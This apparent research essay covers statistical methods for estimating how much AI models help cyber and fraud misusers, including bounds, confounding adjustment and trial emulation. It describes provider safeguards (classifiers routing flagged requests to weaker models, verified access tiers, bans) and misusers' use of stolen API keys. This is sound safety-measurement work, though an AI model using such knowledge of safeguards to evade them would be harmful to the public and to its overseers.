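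The last two requirements fit AI misuse poorly. Pooled accounts and false identities hide true matches. If the analysts had recognised only 15 of the 30 matches, the estimate would double to 2,000. Tips between organisations lower the estimate instead. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic regularly shares its findings with partners in government and industry. A police list that grew partly from such tips would overlap too much with Anthropic's, and 60 matches would cut the estimate to 500. A third list lets statisticians model some of this dependence between lists, but they still have to assume something about people who appear on none of them.

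The last approach makes no assumption about the missing cases and calculates the lowest and highest values the answer could take. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind. Suppose investigators know the outcome for 20 per cent of misusers, and 60 per cent of those caused harm, which is 12 per cent of all misusers. If none of the remaining 80 per cent caused harm, the true share is 12 per cent, and if all of them did, it is 92 per cent. The width of the range always equals the missing fraction, here 80 percentage points. Srivastava and Sah propose the same technique for incident databases, which over-represent highly visible events, and note that the range widens as the share of unreported incidents grows.

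Such bounds would be very wide for Anthropic's study. If the dataset held a quarter of all the cyber misusers on Claude in each half-year, which is a generous assumption, the share at medium risk or higher would lie between 8 and 83 per cent in the first half-year and between 14 and 89 per cent in the second, so it could have risen or fallen sharply. An uplift estimate, which compares misusers who have AI access with those who don't, has the same difficulty. If investigators know outcomes for only 20 per cent of each group, and 60 per cent of the known cases in each group caused harm, the difference in harm rates could be anything from −80 to +80 percentage points. If harm is measured in dollars, there may be no upper bound, because one unseen case could exceed all the others combined.

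Analysts can narrow these ranges by adding assumptions one at a time. In the first example, the upper limit falls from 92 to 60 per cent if misusers with unknown outcomes are no more likely to have caused harm than those with known outcomes. This assumption is reasonable where investigations usually start because of harm, but it fails if the most capable misusers do the most damage and hide it best.

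## Access arrangements as interventions

An uplift estimate compares people who had access to a model with similar people who did not. An access arrangement is a rule or event that creates this difference by determining who can use which model, and with which safeguards. An analyst can study an arrangement the way a medical researcher studies a drug, once they know who it covers, what rule decides this, and what people without access have instead. The analyst also needs usable variation, meaning similar people, or the same people at different times, whose access differed.

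| Arrangement | Who gets or loses access, and by what rule | What people without access have instead | Usable variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | Anyone with an account, from a given date | Older models and rivals' models | One start date, sometimes later on some platforms |
| Invitation-only release | Organisations that the developer selects | The best generally available model | Successive waves of invitations |
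| Identity-verified tiers | People who apply and pass checks | The same or a similar model with stricter safeguards | Approval dates, rejections, changes in the rules |
| Automatic blocking or routing | Requests that a classifier flags | A weaker model's answer, or none | Changes to the classifier; requests that it only just flags or passes |
| Account bans | People whose conduct looks like a violation | A new or stolen account, or another provider | Ban dates and mistaken bans |
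| Regional restrictions | People in certain countries | Rivals' models, or access through an intermediary | Borders, and dates when the list of countries changes |
| Temporary withdrawal | All users, or all users of a certain kind | Older models and rivals' models | One date when access stops and another when it returns |
| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads the model | Hosted models and older open-weight ones | One start date and no end date |

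The rule that determines who has access affects how similar users with and without access are. Providers ban people for what they seem to have done, so banned and unbanned users differ before the ban takes effect. A release date doesn't depend on any one misuser's plans, but a general release reaches everyone at once and leaves no comparison group. Regional restrictions do leave one, but countries also differ in policing, income and existing criminal groups, and a provider sees only where a user appears to be.

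Open-weight release is the only arrangement in the table that nobody can reverse. When a company withdraws a hosted model and later restores it, an analyst can check whether harm falls and then rises again. With an open-weight model, the analyst can only compare harm before and after the release, and it is hard to rule out other changes around that time as the cause of any difference.

### Invitations and identity checks

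In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not offer it to the public. *Claude Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google and JPMorganChase among the launch partners and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Everyone else had Anthropic's public models. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations, all with code where a successful attack could be catastrophic.

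The June group waited about two months longer, so it could serve as a comparison group for the April group. An analyst could estimate how many more flaws a company fixed because it had the model early. The comparison would be imperfect because the June group had more organisations from industries such as power, water and healthcare. The main limitation for estimating uplift, though, is that neither group is likely to contain many misusers.

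OpenAI relies more on identity checks. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets verified users do sensitive security work with fewer interruptions. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) also describes an invitation-only route to more permissive models. At the time, monitors were sending high-risk traffic on GPT-5.3-Codex, then OpenAI's strongest model for security work, to the weaker GPT-5.2. *Cyber Safety* explains that affected users could regain the stronger model by joining the programme. Some people therefore verified their identity because the monitors had flagged them, so differences between verified users and everyone else would partly reflect how dangerous their work looks.

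In April OpenAI opened the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that customers in the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work and has extra abilities, such as analysing programs without their source code. The first organisations to join, listed in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), include Bank of America, Citi, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Companies like these would have had strong security teams without the model, so comparing them with the average company would overstate the model's effect.

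The programme, now called Daybreak, has since produced a somewhat better comparison. In November OpenAI released the more powerful GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers in the Red tier, which covers authorised offensive testing. The other approved Red customers were to get it over the following weeks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Both groups had passed the tier's vetting, but they may still differ because OpenAI chose who got access first.

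Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes the cyber safeguards for approved security professionals. Until 6 October 2026 it had a single level of access, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now describes three:

| Tier | Who can apply | Default user limit | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | None | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that do authorised offensive testing | 75 | Two weeks |
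| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

Rejected applicants keep access to the generally available models with their usual safeguards, and can apply again after seven days. An organisation that applies for a higher tier but already qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while it waits. Comparing teams that have Red Team Access with teams waiting for it therefore often means comparing Red Team Access with Defense Access rather than with ordinary access.

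All of these programmes could help show what AI does for defenders. They would provide evidence about misusers only if enough misusers applied, and a requirement to show a passport or a security certification presumably discourages most of them.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

Automatic routing reaches misusers because it applies to anyone who sends a request. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for sensitive requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered requests that the classifiers flagged as involving cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as attempts at distillation, which is training a competing model on Claude's answers. Anthropic told users about each switch, and its early data showed no switch in more than 95 per cent of sessions.

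The system routes requests rather than people, so one misuser can get Fable 5 for nine requests and Opus 4.8 for the tenth. The same flag can also give one person a weaker answer and another person none. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a later version of the system that sends flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5 and still sends offensive cyber requests to Opus 4.8. If users turn switching off, the conversation pauses instead. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get no substitute answer unless they set one up.

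Users sometimes partly determine their own assignment. For certain GPT-5.6 requests that need extra safety checks, OpenAI lets people either wait or retry with a faster and possibly less capable model, so patience affects who gets which model. A user's history can also matter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions work on factoring "account trust signals" into the safeguards. If past conduct changes how identical requests are treated, a comparison of flagged with unflagged requests also compares distrusted users with trusted ones.

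Under OpenAI's rules for outside developers, people can lose access for reasons that have little to do with their own conduct. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily cut off a whole organisation when suspicious activity passes a threshold, unless the organisation gives each of its users a separate identifier. One person's requests can then cause hundreds of others to lose access. This variation in access is useful for measuring what those people do without the model, though few of them are likely to be misusers.

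Anthropic also retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August, without changing the model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports about 85 per cent fewer biology-related switches to Opus 5 in testing. The change reached Anthropic's own apps on 6 August and was due to reach other companies' cloud platforms later. In between, people were using the same model with different safeguards, which allows an unusually clean comparison. That comparison would show how much the broader filter had hindered ordinary users but very little about uplift, because the new classifier mainly let through everyday health and education questions, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

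### Consistency

Causal estimates rely on the consistency assumption: if a person has access, the harm they are observed to cause equals Y(1), their potential outcome with access. This sounds like a tautology, but it requires that "access" mean one thing, or at least that any differences between versions of it not affect harm. If access comes in several versions that do affect harm, there is no single Y(1). The average harm among people with access is then

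average harm = Σ (share of people with version k) × (average harm of people with version k)

and it can change when the shares change, even if no version becomes more or less dangerous.

For example, suppose that similar misusers cause $12,000 of harm a year with a model in an automated coding tool, $6,000 with the same model in a heavily filtered chat window, and $5,000 without it. In spring, half of those with access use each version. They cause $9,000 on average, so the apparent effect of access is $4,000. By autumn, 90 per cent use the chat window. Average harm is now $6,600 and the apparent effect is $1,600. An analyst who recorded only whether people had access would conclude that the model had become much less dangerous. (All of these figures are invented.)

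Real access arrangements often differ in several of these ways at once. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text by which providers charge). Fable 5 launched at $10 and $50, with different safeguards and a different set of customers. At launch, subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June and were to pay separately after that. A drop in misuse at that point might have been due to the price alone.

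The interface can matter as much as the model. Since August 2026, business customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this arrangement carries much less risk than direct access. A variable called "has access to Mythos 5" would group these customers with a penetration tester who can ask the model to write an exploit.

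Guru and colleagues found statistically indistinguishable risk profiles among banned misusers who used only the chat window, only agentic coding tools, or only a direct software connection. This doesn't show that the interface makes no difference, because the misusers chose their own interfaces. If less capable misusers tended to choose the coding tools because those tools did more of the work, the tools could have added a lot to what they achieved, and their scores could still match everyone else's.

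Some measures in the bundle affect how much misuse is recorded as well as how much harm occurs. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including traffic from business customers. Investigators can therefore find misuse that would otherwise leave no trace, but misusers who know about the policy may go elsewhere, so recorded misuse could rise even as actual misuse falls.

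An analyst can define the treatment more narrowly, for example as Fable 5 in the coding tool, with the June 2026 classifiers and at the subscription price, compared with Opus 4.8 on the same terms. This makes the estimate easier to interpret but leaves fewer cases. It is also legitimate to estimate the effect of the whole bundle of model, tool, classifiers and price, and a company often needs that estimate if it plans to offer the same bundle again. The result applies only to that bundle, not to the model in general.

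### The model and its safeguards

The most important parts of the bundle to separate are the model and its safeguards. Suppose a misuser would cause the following harm in a year under each combination, again with invented numbers:

| | With safeguards | Without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| Newer model | $5,500 | $15,000 |

When people already have the older model with safeguards, releasing the newer model with safeguards adds $500 of harm. Removing the newer model's safeguards adds another $9,500. The total is $10,000, but there is no unique way to divide it between the model and the safeguards. Removing the older model's safeguards first would add $2,000, and then releasing the newer model without safeguards would add $8,000. The newer model's contribution is $500 or $8,000, depending on whether safeguards are in place.

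OpenAI's April expansion changed the model and its safeguards together. GPT-5.4-Cyber refuses less than GPT-5.4 and can also do more, so comparing their users would mix the two effects. The lower tier helps a little, because approved customers there get existing models with fewer blocks. Comparing these customers with unverified users of the same model would isolate the effect of the safeguards if the two groups were otherwise similar. Comparing them with GPT-5.4-Cyber users would still mix the effects of new abilities and fewer refusals.

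Anthropic's pairs of models are better suited to the purpose. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted, and the same is true of their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores of 74.6 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks on which the safeguards intervened. The gap would be far larger on tasks that the safeguards target. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on its offensive hacking tests.

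These comparisons isolate the safeguards because the same testers run the same tasks on both versions. In deployment, vetted organisations use Mythos and the public uses Fable, so a difference in recorded misuse could reflect the vetting, the safeguards or both.

The distinction also affects how to interpret an absence of misuse. Anthropic reported in September that, apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse cases it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved a Fable or Mythos model. This is some evidence that Fable 5 was not widely misused with its safeguards in place, but almost none about the model without them, so it does not show that these models provide little uplift. When a Fable 5 user's hacking request was flagged, Opus 4.8, which was already available, answered instead, so the release gave misusers new help only with requests that the classifiers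 let through. Fable 5 was also available for less than three of the nine months, and Anthropic selected the cases for being notable.

### Assigned and actual access

People do not always end up with the access an arrangement assigns them. On Anthropic's individual and Team plans, approval for the Cyber Verification Program takes effect automatically, and on a Team plan it covers every user, including those who never asked for it. On most other products, approval takes effect only after an administrator turns it on for particular users or projects. Even then, a person may never send a request that the usual safeguards would have blocked.

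OpenAI's programme has similar gaps. OpenAI notes that an approved developer who leaves the Daybreak setting out of a request to the GPT-6.1 Terra model gets the standard safeguards. Approval for Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra.

Approved accounts that never use the permission lower the average effect of granting it without changing the effect of using it. A small average gain across a programme is therefore a poor guide to how much the permission helps someone determined to use it.

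People can also lose approved access for reasons unrelated to how they used it. OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue access from some individuals because of a technical issue in its verification process. This error is closer to random assignment than a ban is, although it may have affected some kinds of applicants more than others.

Misusers can get access that nobody assigned to them. In the spring of 2026 an activist hacker attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys, according to Anthropic's September report. An API key is a credential that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense, so the attacker's requests appear in the logs under a legitimate customer's account. An analyst who sorted harm by account would blame a group that had done nothing wrong. An analyst who knew the attacker's identity but sorted people by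 the access they had been offered would count the attacks as harm done without access, which would make access look less dangerous than it is.

The opposite error is also possible. Anthropic describes a criminal group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. A malicious customer might sincerely tell investigators that Claude had helped.

Stolen access does not get around every restriction. Another group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. Providers are also making stolen keys less useful. Defense Access currently requires organisations to replace API keys at least every seven days, and it will ban long-lived keys from 15 December 2026. If fewer people use the model without permission as a result, the effect of assignment will grow even if the model helps each misuser exactly as much as before.

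### Decisions about release and decisions about safeguards

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm would occur with the model available in the planned form, and how much would occur without it. Release dates, successive invitations, regional restrictions and temporary withdrawals can help estimate the difference because they change whether people have the model at all. The US government's forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is an example. An open-weight release also helps, but the developer learns the result only after the release has become irreversible.

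Routing, classifier updates and verified tiers that relax the safeguards on an existing model can show only whether a safeguard is worth keeping. In the invented table above, they could reveal the $9,500 of harm that the newer model's safeguards prevent, but not the $500 added by releasing the guarded model. Bans concern the narrower decision of whether to exclude people already under suspicion.

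Evidence about releasing a model with safeguards also doesn't settle whether to release it without them. When a provider withdraws Fable 5 and restores it, the change in harm reflects access to a model that sends sensitive requests elsewhere. A company deciding whether to publish the weights of an equally capable model needs the $15,000 figure in the table, because users could remove any safeguards. Project Glasswing does provide a powerful model with fewer safeguards, but its users are banks, software companies and hospitals.

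## Differences between users with and without access

Confounders can bias a raw comparison of misusers with and without access. A confounder that shifts access and harm in the same direction makes uplift look too large, and one that shifts them in opposite directions makes it look too small.

### Six confounders

People set on causing harm look harder for tools than people who are merely curious, and they would also do more damage without a model. Differences in intent therefore usually make estimates of uplift too high. The bias reverses where access requires an identity check, because people with the worst intentions are the least likely to identify themselves.

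Differences in skill probably also make uplift look larger than it is. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied how people on underground forums discuss AI, using 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and a further sample that runs to July 2026. People who could already program found coding assistants useful, mostly for routine work, while beginners got more out of ready-made scripts. Many forum members took up Claude in early 2026, but beginners still complained about the results. If beginners give up and experts carry on, the remaining users will be more skilled than the non-users. This evidence is indirect because the study examined what people wrote about AI, not what they achieved with it, and the researchers note that the most effective users may have little reason to post.

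Criminals with more money can buy more subscriptions, servers and staff, all of which help them with or without AI. The clearest published example comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. It compared cryptocurrency scams that had visibly paid Chinese sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software, with scams that had not. Scams with such payments took in $3.2 million each on average and the others $719,000, according to *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026), which a US Senate committee received in January. Burns Koven interprets the 4.5-fold gap as a sign that AI makes scams more effective.

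Some of the difference may be due to AI, but the testimony also reports large differences for other purchases. Scams that used phishing kits did 688 times better in dollar terms than regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk did 238 times better. A kit is unlikely to make the same scammer 688 times richer. More likely, large organisations buy more of everything. As an invented example, suppose criminal syndicates earn 100 times as much as small scammers, and run 35 per cent of the scams with AI purchases but only 7 per cent of the others. The scams with AI purchases would then earn 4.5 times as much on average even if AI added nothing. The comparison could also hide a real effect, because it counts scams that paid for AI by card or used a free model as having no AI.

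The groups people belong to affect which tools they hear about and what they contribute to a crime. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine fraud communities on Dread, a darknet forum, and divided the fraud business into six stages, from hacking to money laundering. The 8.8 per cent of the 50,761 accounts that were active in three or more stages wrote 48.4 per cent of all posts and comments. Such well-connected people presumably learn about new tools early and have more partners, which would make the uplift from AI look larger than it is.

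Conversely, the division of labour can lead an analyst to undercount the harm done with AI. Sundriyal and colleagues found that generative AI had spread widely in the communities that share knowledge about hacking, stolen cards and fraud techniques, but barely at all in those concerned with forged documents, banks and laundering. If a hacker uses AI to steal data and a launderer turns the data into cash without it, an analyst who attributes the money to the launderer will record it as harm done without AI.

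Prior criminal activity predicts future harm and can make a person either more or less likely to have access. Active criminals learn about useful tools from one another, which makes them more likely to have access and exaggerates the estimated uplift. But bans remove access from many of the worst offenders, so comparing them with people who kept their accounts could make the model appear to reduce harm.

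Some misusers stay off monitored services because they expect the provider to investigate them. If the same caution keeps them out of prison, they may do more harm over a career than careless people who use a commercial model, and comparing the two groups would then underestimate uplift. However, investigators also trace less of the harm that cautious people do, which biases the estimate upward.

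The net effect of these biases is unknown, so an analyst cannot treat the raw gap as an upper limit on uplift just because differences in skill and money tend to inflate it.

### Stratification

The earlier example of confounding had 100 skilled misusers, 80 of whom used AI, and 100 unskilled ones, 20 of whom did. Suppose that without AI, skilled misusers succeed in 30 per cent of their attempts and unskilled ones in 5 per cent, and that using AI raises either rate by 3 percentage points. Most of the calculations below use these 200 invented people.

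| | AI users | Their success rate | Non-users | Their success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 80 | 33% | 20 | 30% |
| Unskilled | 20 | 8% | 80 | 5% |
| Everyone | 100 | 28% | 100 | 10% |

The raw gap is 18 percentage points, six times the true effect. Stratification, which compares people only with others of equal skill, recovers the 3 points in each group. To get a single figure, the analyst averages over the groups:

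effect = Σ (share of misusers in group g) × (success of users in g − success of non-users in g)

The estimated effect is the same in both groups here, so the average doesn't depend on each group's share. It would if skilled people gained more from AI, as the forum discussions suggest. In that case, weighting each group's effect by its share of all misusers would give the average effect over all misusers, and weighting by its share of AI users would give the average effect on those who have AI.

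Stratification becomes impractical when there are many confounders. Six confounders with three levels each make 729 groups. If Anthropic's 832 banned accounts were spread evenly over them, most groups would hold a single account, with no other account to compare it to.

### Behaviour after access

A provider knows much more about what people do on its service than about who they were before they arrived. It is therefore tempting to use the sophistication of people's requests as a stand-in for skill. The causal diagram shows why this is a mistake:

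```
skill                →  access to the model
skill                →  success
skill                →  sophistication of the work
access to the model  →  sophistication of the work
sophistication       →  success
access to the model  →  success
```

Skill affects both access and success, so the analyst should adjust for it. Adjusting for the sophistication of people's work, however, would remove part of the model's effect, because the model helps misusers partly by making their work more sophisticated. If AI helped only by improving phishing emails, comparing users and non-users with equally good emails would show no uplift.

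*Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* (Baumeister, Leiva‐Escobar and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Thiazides, a type of blood-pressure drug, may cause tooth decay by drying the mouth. A study that compared only patients with equally dry mouths would miss this effect. Statisticians call a variable on the path from cause to effect, such as dry mouth, a mediator.

Sophistication is also a collider, since skill and access both affect it. Suppose skilled misusers always do sophisticated work, while unskilled ones do so only with AI. An analyst who looks only at sophisticated work might find 100 AI users, 80 of them skilled, and 20 non-users, all of them skilled. If the users succeed 28 per cent of the time and the non-users 30 per cent, AI appears to reduce success by 2 points even if it raises everyone's chance of success by 3 points, because the non-users in this sample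 are an unusually able group.

In Anthropic's study of banned accounts, Claude grades a person's skill from the prompts and tool use on the account. A beginner who has learned from the model for three months may therefore look like an expert, and adjusting for this grade could hide uplift.

It is safer to use characteristics recorded before access began, such as old forum posts, criminal records or earlier spending. A provider comparing a new model with an older one can also grade people's skill from requests they made to the older model before the new one came out. The grade will still reflect the older model's help, but the new model cannot have affected it.

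### Matching, weighting and doubly robust estimation

Three other methods can handle more characteristics than stratification can. In the formulas below, D is 1 for people with access and 0 for people without, Y is the outcome, and X is the set of all characteristics recorded before access. The propensity score e(X) is the probability that a person with characteristics X has access. In the illustration, it is 0.8 for skilled misusers and 0.2 for unskilled ones.

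Matching pairs each user with one or more non-users who have similar characteristics, or a similar propensity score:

effect on users = (1/N₁) Σ over users (Yᵢ − average Y of the people matched to i)

where N₁ is the number of users. In the illustration there are 80 skilled users but only 20 skilled non-users, so each skilled non-user has to serve as the match for four people. The answer is again 3 points, but it depends heavily on those 20.

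Inverse propensity weighting keeps everyone and gives more weight to people whose access was surprising:

effect = (1/N) Σ [DᵢYᵢ / e(Xᵢ) − (1 − Dᵢ)Yᵢ / (1 − e(Xᵢ))]

Each skilled user counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people and each unskilled user as 1/0.2 = 5. The 80 skilled users then represent 100 people, as do the 20 unskilled users, and the weighted success rate for all users is 20.5 per cent. The same procedure gives non-users a rate of 17.5 per cent, which is 3 percentage points lower.

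Doubly robust estimation combines the propensity score with predictions of the outcome. Let μ₁(X) be the predicted outcome with access and μ₀(X) the predicted outcome without it. Then

effect = (1/N) Σ [μ₁(Xᵢ) − μ₀(Xᵢ) + Dᵢ(Yᵢ − μ₁(Xᵢ)) / e(Xᵢ) − (1 − Dᵢ)(Yᵢ − μ₀(Xᵢ)) / (1 − e(Xᵢ))]

The last two terms use the errors in the predictions to correct the estimate. Suppose an analyst predicts that unskilled users succeed 12 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 8. The predictions alone give an effect of 3 points for skilled misusers and 7 for unskilled ones, or 5 on average. But the 20 unskilled users do 4 points worse than predicted and each is weighted as five people, which lowers the average over all 200 misusers by 2 points and returns the estimate to 3. If instead the predictions are right and the propensity scores are wrong, the errors average zero, so the correction doesn't change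 the estimate on average. In large samples the method therefore needs only one of the two models to be right.

All these methods depend on two assumptions. One is that there is no unmeasured confounding, so that among people with the same X, access is unrelated to what they would achieve with or without the model. No test on the data can confirm this. The other is overlap, which means that for every X, some people have access and some don't:

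0 < P(D = 1 | X) < 1

Analysts can check overlap from the propensity scores, and often drop people whose scores are close to 0 or 1. The estimate then applies only to the people who remain, which in studies of misuse could exclude the most important cases. If John Hultquist of Google is right that all threat actors now use AI, adjustment can't solve this problem for professional espionage groups, because there are none without AI to compare them with.

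### Emulating a trial

Epidemiologists often plan an observational study by describing the randomised trial they would run if they could, then reproducing each part of it as closely as the records allow. This is called target trial emulation. Baumeister and colleagues list the parts as eligibility, treatment strategies, assignment, follow-up, outcome, the effect to be estimated and the analysis. Time zero is the moment when a person becomes eligible, starts one of the strategies and enters follow-up.

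Nobody appears to have published such a study of misuse. This is one that a provider could attempt, to find out whether a new model helps people commit more fraud than the older one:

| Part | The trial nobody could run | A version based on records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | People who commit fraud and have never used the new model | Accounts whose requests to the older model in the past 180 days meet a fixed definition of fraud |
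| Strategies | Start using the new model, or stay with the older one | The same |
| Assignment | At random | By the users' own choice, which the analyst treats as random among people with the same recorded skill, spending and history |
| Time zero | The day of assignment | The first request to the new model; for the comparison group, a request to the older model in the same week |
| Follow-up | Six months | Six months, continuing after any ban |
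| Outcome | Money stolen | Losses that banks or police trace to the person |

Investigators can apply the definition of fraud years later, as long as they use only requests made before time zero. If they used later requests, the new model could influence who entered the study.

A clear time zero prevents a mistake that is easy to make with logs. Suppose a study begins in January, measures the time to each person's first successful fraud, and counts anyone who adopts AI before that success as an AI user. Someone who adopts AI in June must have had no success from January to May, or the study would have counted them as a non-user. Treating those five months as time with AI makes AI look less helpful than it is. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because patients counted as treated in such a study cannot have died before treatment began.

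The other mistake is to study people who have been using the model for some time. Those who found it useless have left, which makes uplift look larger, and the provider has banned the most reckless, which makes uplift look smaller. A similar error affected research on hormone replacement therapy. Studies that included long-standing users misled doctors by suggesting that the therapy protected women against heart disease, but randomised trials later showed that it did not.

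Follow-up is the weakest part of the misuse version. The provider's logs of a user end when the user is banned, and banned users are likely to be among the more harmful. If the new model's safeguards also catch people sooner, ending follow-up at the ban would miss more harm in the group with that model than in the other group. The outcome in the table therefore comes from bank and police records, although linking these to pseudonymous accounts would often be impossible.

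Target trial emulation mainly prevents timing errors and poor choices of comparison group, which, according to *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, account for many disagreements between observational studies and trials. It does not remove bias from unrecorded confounders.

### A test against an experiment

Analysts rarely find out whether an adjusted estimate was right. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) describes an exception, using data from the first two weeks of December 2022, when Microsoft was releasing a Windows feature in two ways. In an experiment on 435,170 devices, Microsoft switched the feature on for a random 2.6 per cent. Among 445,286 similar devices outside the experiment, the owners of 4.5 per cent had turned it on themselves. This let Young and Dillon adjust the comparison between owners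 who did and did not opt in, and see whether the result matched the experiment.

About 69 per cent of the devices whose owners opted in were in the most heavily used category, compared with 45 per cent of the others. Young and Dillon adjusted for total use, browser use, region, manufacturer, type of user and several technical characteristics.

The adjustment worked for a general measure of device performance, whose units have no public meaning because Microsoft disguised the measure before publishing the data. The raw gap was 1.208. Dropping devices with extreme propensity scores, nearly a third of the sample, reduced it to 0.552, and doubly robust estimation reduced it to 0.206. The experiment gave 0.210 for comparable devices. The standard errors were 0.056 and 0.077, so the close match is partly luck, but the method clearly removed most of the bias.

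The result depended on careful modelling. Young and Dillon tuned their machine-learning models on held-out data and averaged over 50 runs. The worst-fitting models did no better than the raw comparison, and a random forest with default settings gave an estimate of about −55.

No method matched the experiment on the outcome that the feature was designed to change. The best adjusted estimate was that the feature made this outcome about 54 percentage points less likely, while the experiment gave 43. The data, devices and methods were the same as for the other outcomes. Young and Dillon suspect that their data lacked a characteristic that affected both adoption and this outcome. Among devices with the feature, the recorded characteristics predicted the outcome barely better than chance.

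Misuse is much harder to study. Microsoft had a complete list of devices and measured performance the same way on those with and without the feature. An AI provider can't observe misusers who don't use its product, and the harm usually occurs outside its platform. Misusers also often lie about who and where they are, while Microsoft's customers had no reason to disguise their region or how much they used their computers. Microsoft also had 20,189 devices whose owners had opted in, far more than the number of serious misusers.

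The failure on the targeted outcome is probably the better guide to misuse. Microsoft routinely collects characteristics that explain general performance, but those characteristics were not the ones that mattered for this outcome. An AI provider similarly collects country, plan, payment method and volume of use to run its business, and none of these is a good measure of criminal ability.

### Negative controls and proxies

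Negative controls can reveal confounding that an analyst has failed to remove. The analyst checks for an apparent effect on a negative control outcome, which is something the model could not have changed but the suspected confounders would have.

Analysts can check whether the groups differ in ways unrelated to AI by comparing harm from before the model existed. In the illustration, the people who would later adopt AI succeeded 25 per cent of the time in the year before it became available, while those who would not adopt it succeeded 10 per cent of the time. AI cannot explain this 15-point gap, so the groups must differ in some other way. If adjusting for recorded characteristics does not remove the gap in the earlier year, it has probably also left a gap that AI did not cause in the later year.

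A negative control exposure is something that attracts the same kind of person as the model does but could not have caused harm. Fake access to Claude could serve as one, and Hughes and colleagues report a rise in forum scams that offer it. The buyers had the motive and money to get access but received no help from the model. If police seized a fake seller's customer list, they could compare these customers with people who never tried to buy access. Any excess harm among the customers would reflect differences in the people who try to buy access, not an effect of the model. The check would be imperfect, since experienced criminals may be better at spotting a fake offer.

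Negative controls can also give false reassurance. Young and Dillon compared two groups of devices without the feature, one inside the experiment and one outside it, and found no detectable difference on either outcome. The adjusted estimate for the targeted outcome was still wrong, because the bias came from owners who had opted in, and the check did not include them.

When an analyst cannot observe a confounder such as a misuser's skill, they may have a proxy for it, such as the misuser's reputation on a forum. Proxies remove less bias than one might expect. Suppose that reputation correctly classifies 80 per cent of skilled misusers and 80 per cent of unskilled ones, whether or not they use AI. Stratifying the 200 misusers by reputation reduces the apparent effect only from 18 points to 14. Even a proxy that was right 95 per cent of the time would leave an apparent effect of 7 points,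 more than double the true effect. Bias remains because non-users with a good reputation still include more unskilled people than users with the same reputation do.

Proximal causal inference uses two proxies to adjust better for a hidden confounder. One proxy must have no effect on harm, and access must have no effect on the other proxy. Both must also carry enough information about the confounder. These conditions are hard to defend when users deliberately manage their reputations.

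### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis starts from the assumption that some confounding remains and calculates how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion.

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a sensitivity analysis for matched pairs, each made up of one user and one non-user with the same recorded characteristics. If no hidden differences affected access, the two people would have been equally likely to be the user. Rosenbaum's Γ (gamma) is the largest factor by which hidden differences could multiply one person's odds of access relative to the other's. The analyst raises Γ from 1 until the data are compatible with access having no effect.

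Suppose an analyst with no information about skill randomly pairs misusers who use AI with misusers who don't. In pairs where exactly one person succeeds, the successful person is the AI user 3.5 times as often as the non-user. With a very large sample, the analyst could reject the hypothesis of no effect at any Γ below 3.5. In the illustration, however, skilled misusers have odds of 4 to 1 of adopting AI and unskilled ones have odds of 1 to 4, so skill multiplies the odds by 16, which is well above 3.5. Because Rosenbaum's bounds allow for the worst case, in which the hidden factor predicts success almost perfectly, exceeding 3.5 means only that the true effect could be zero.

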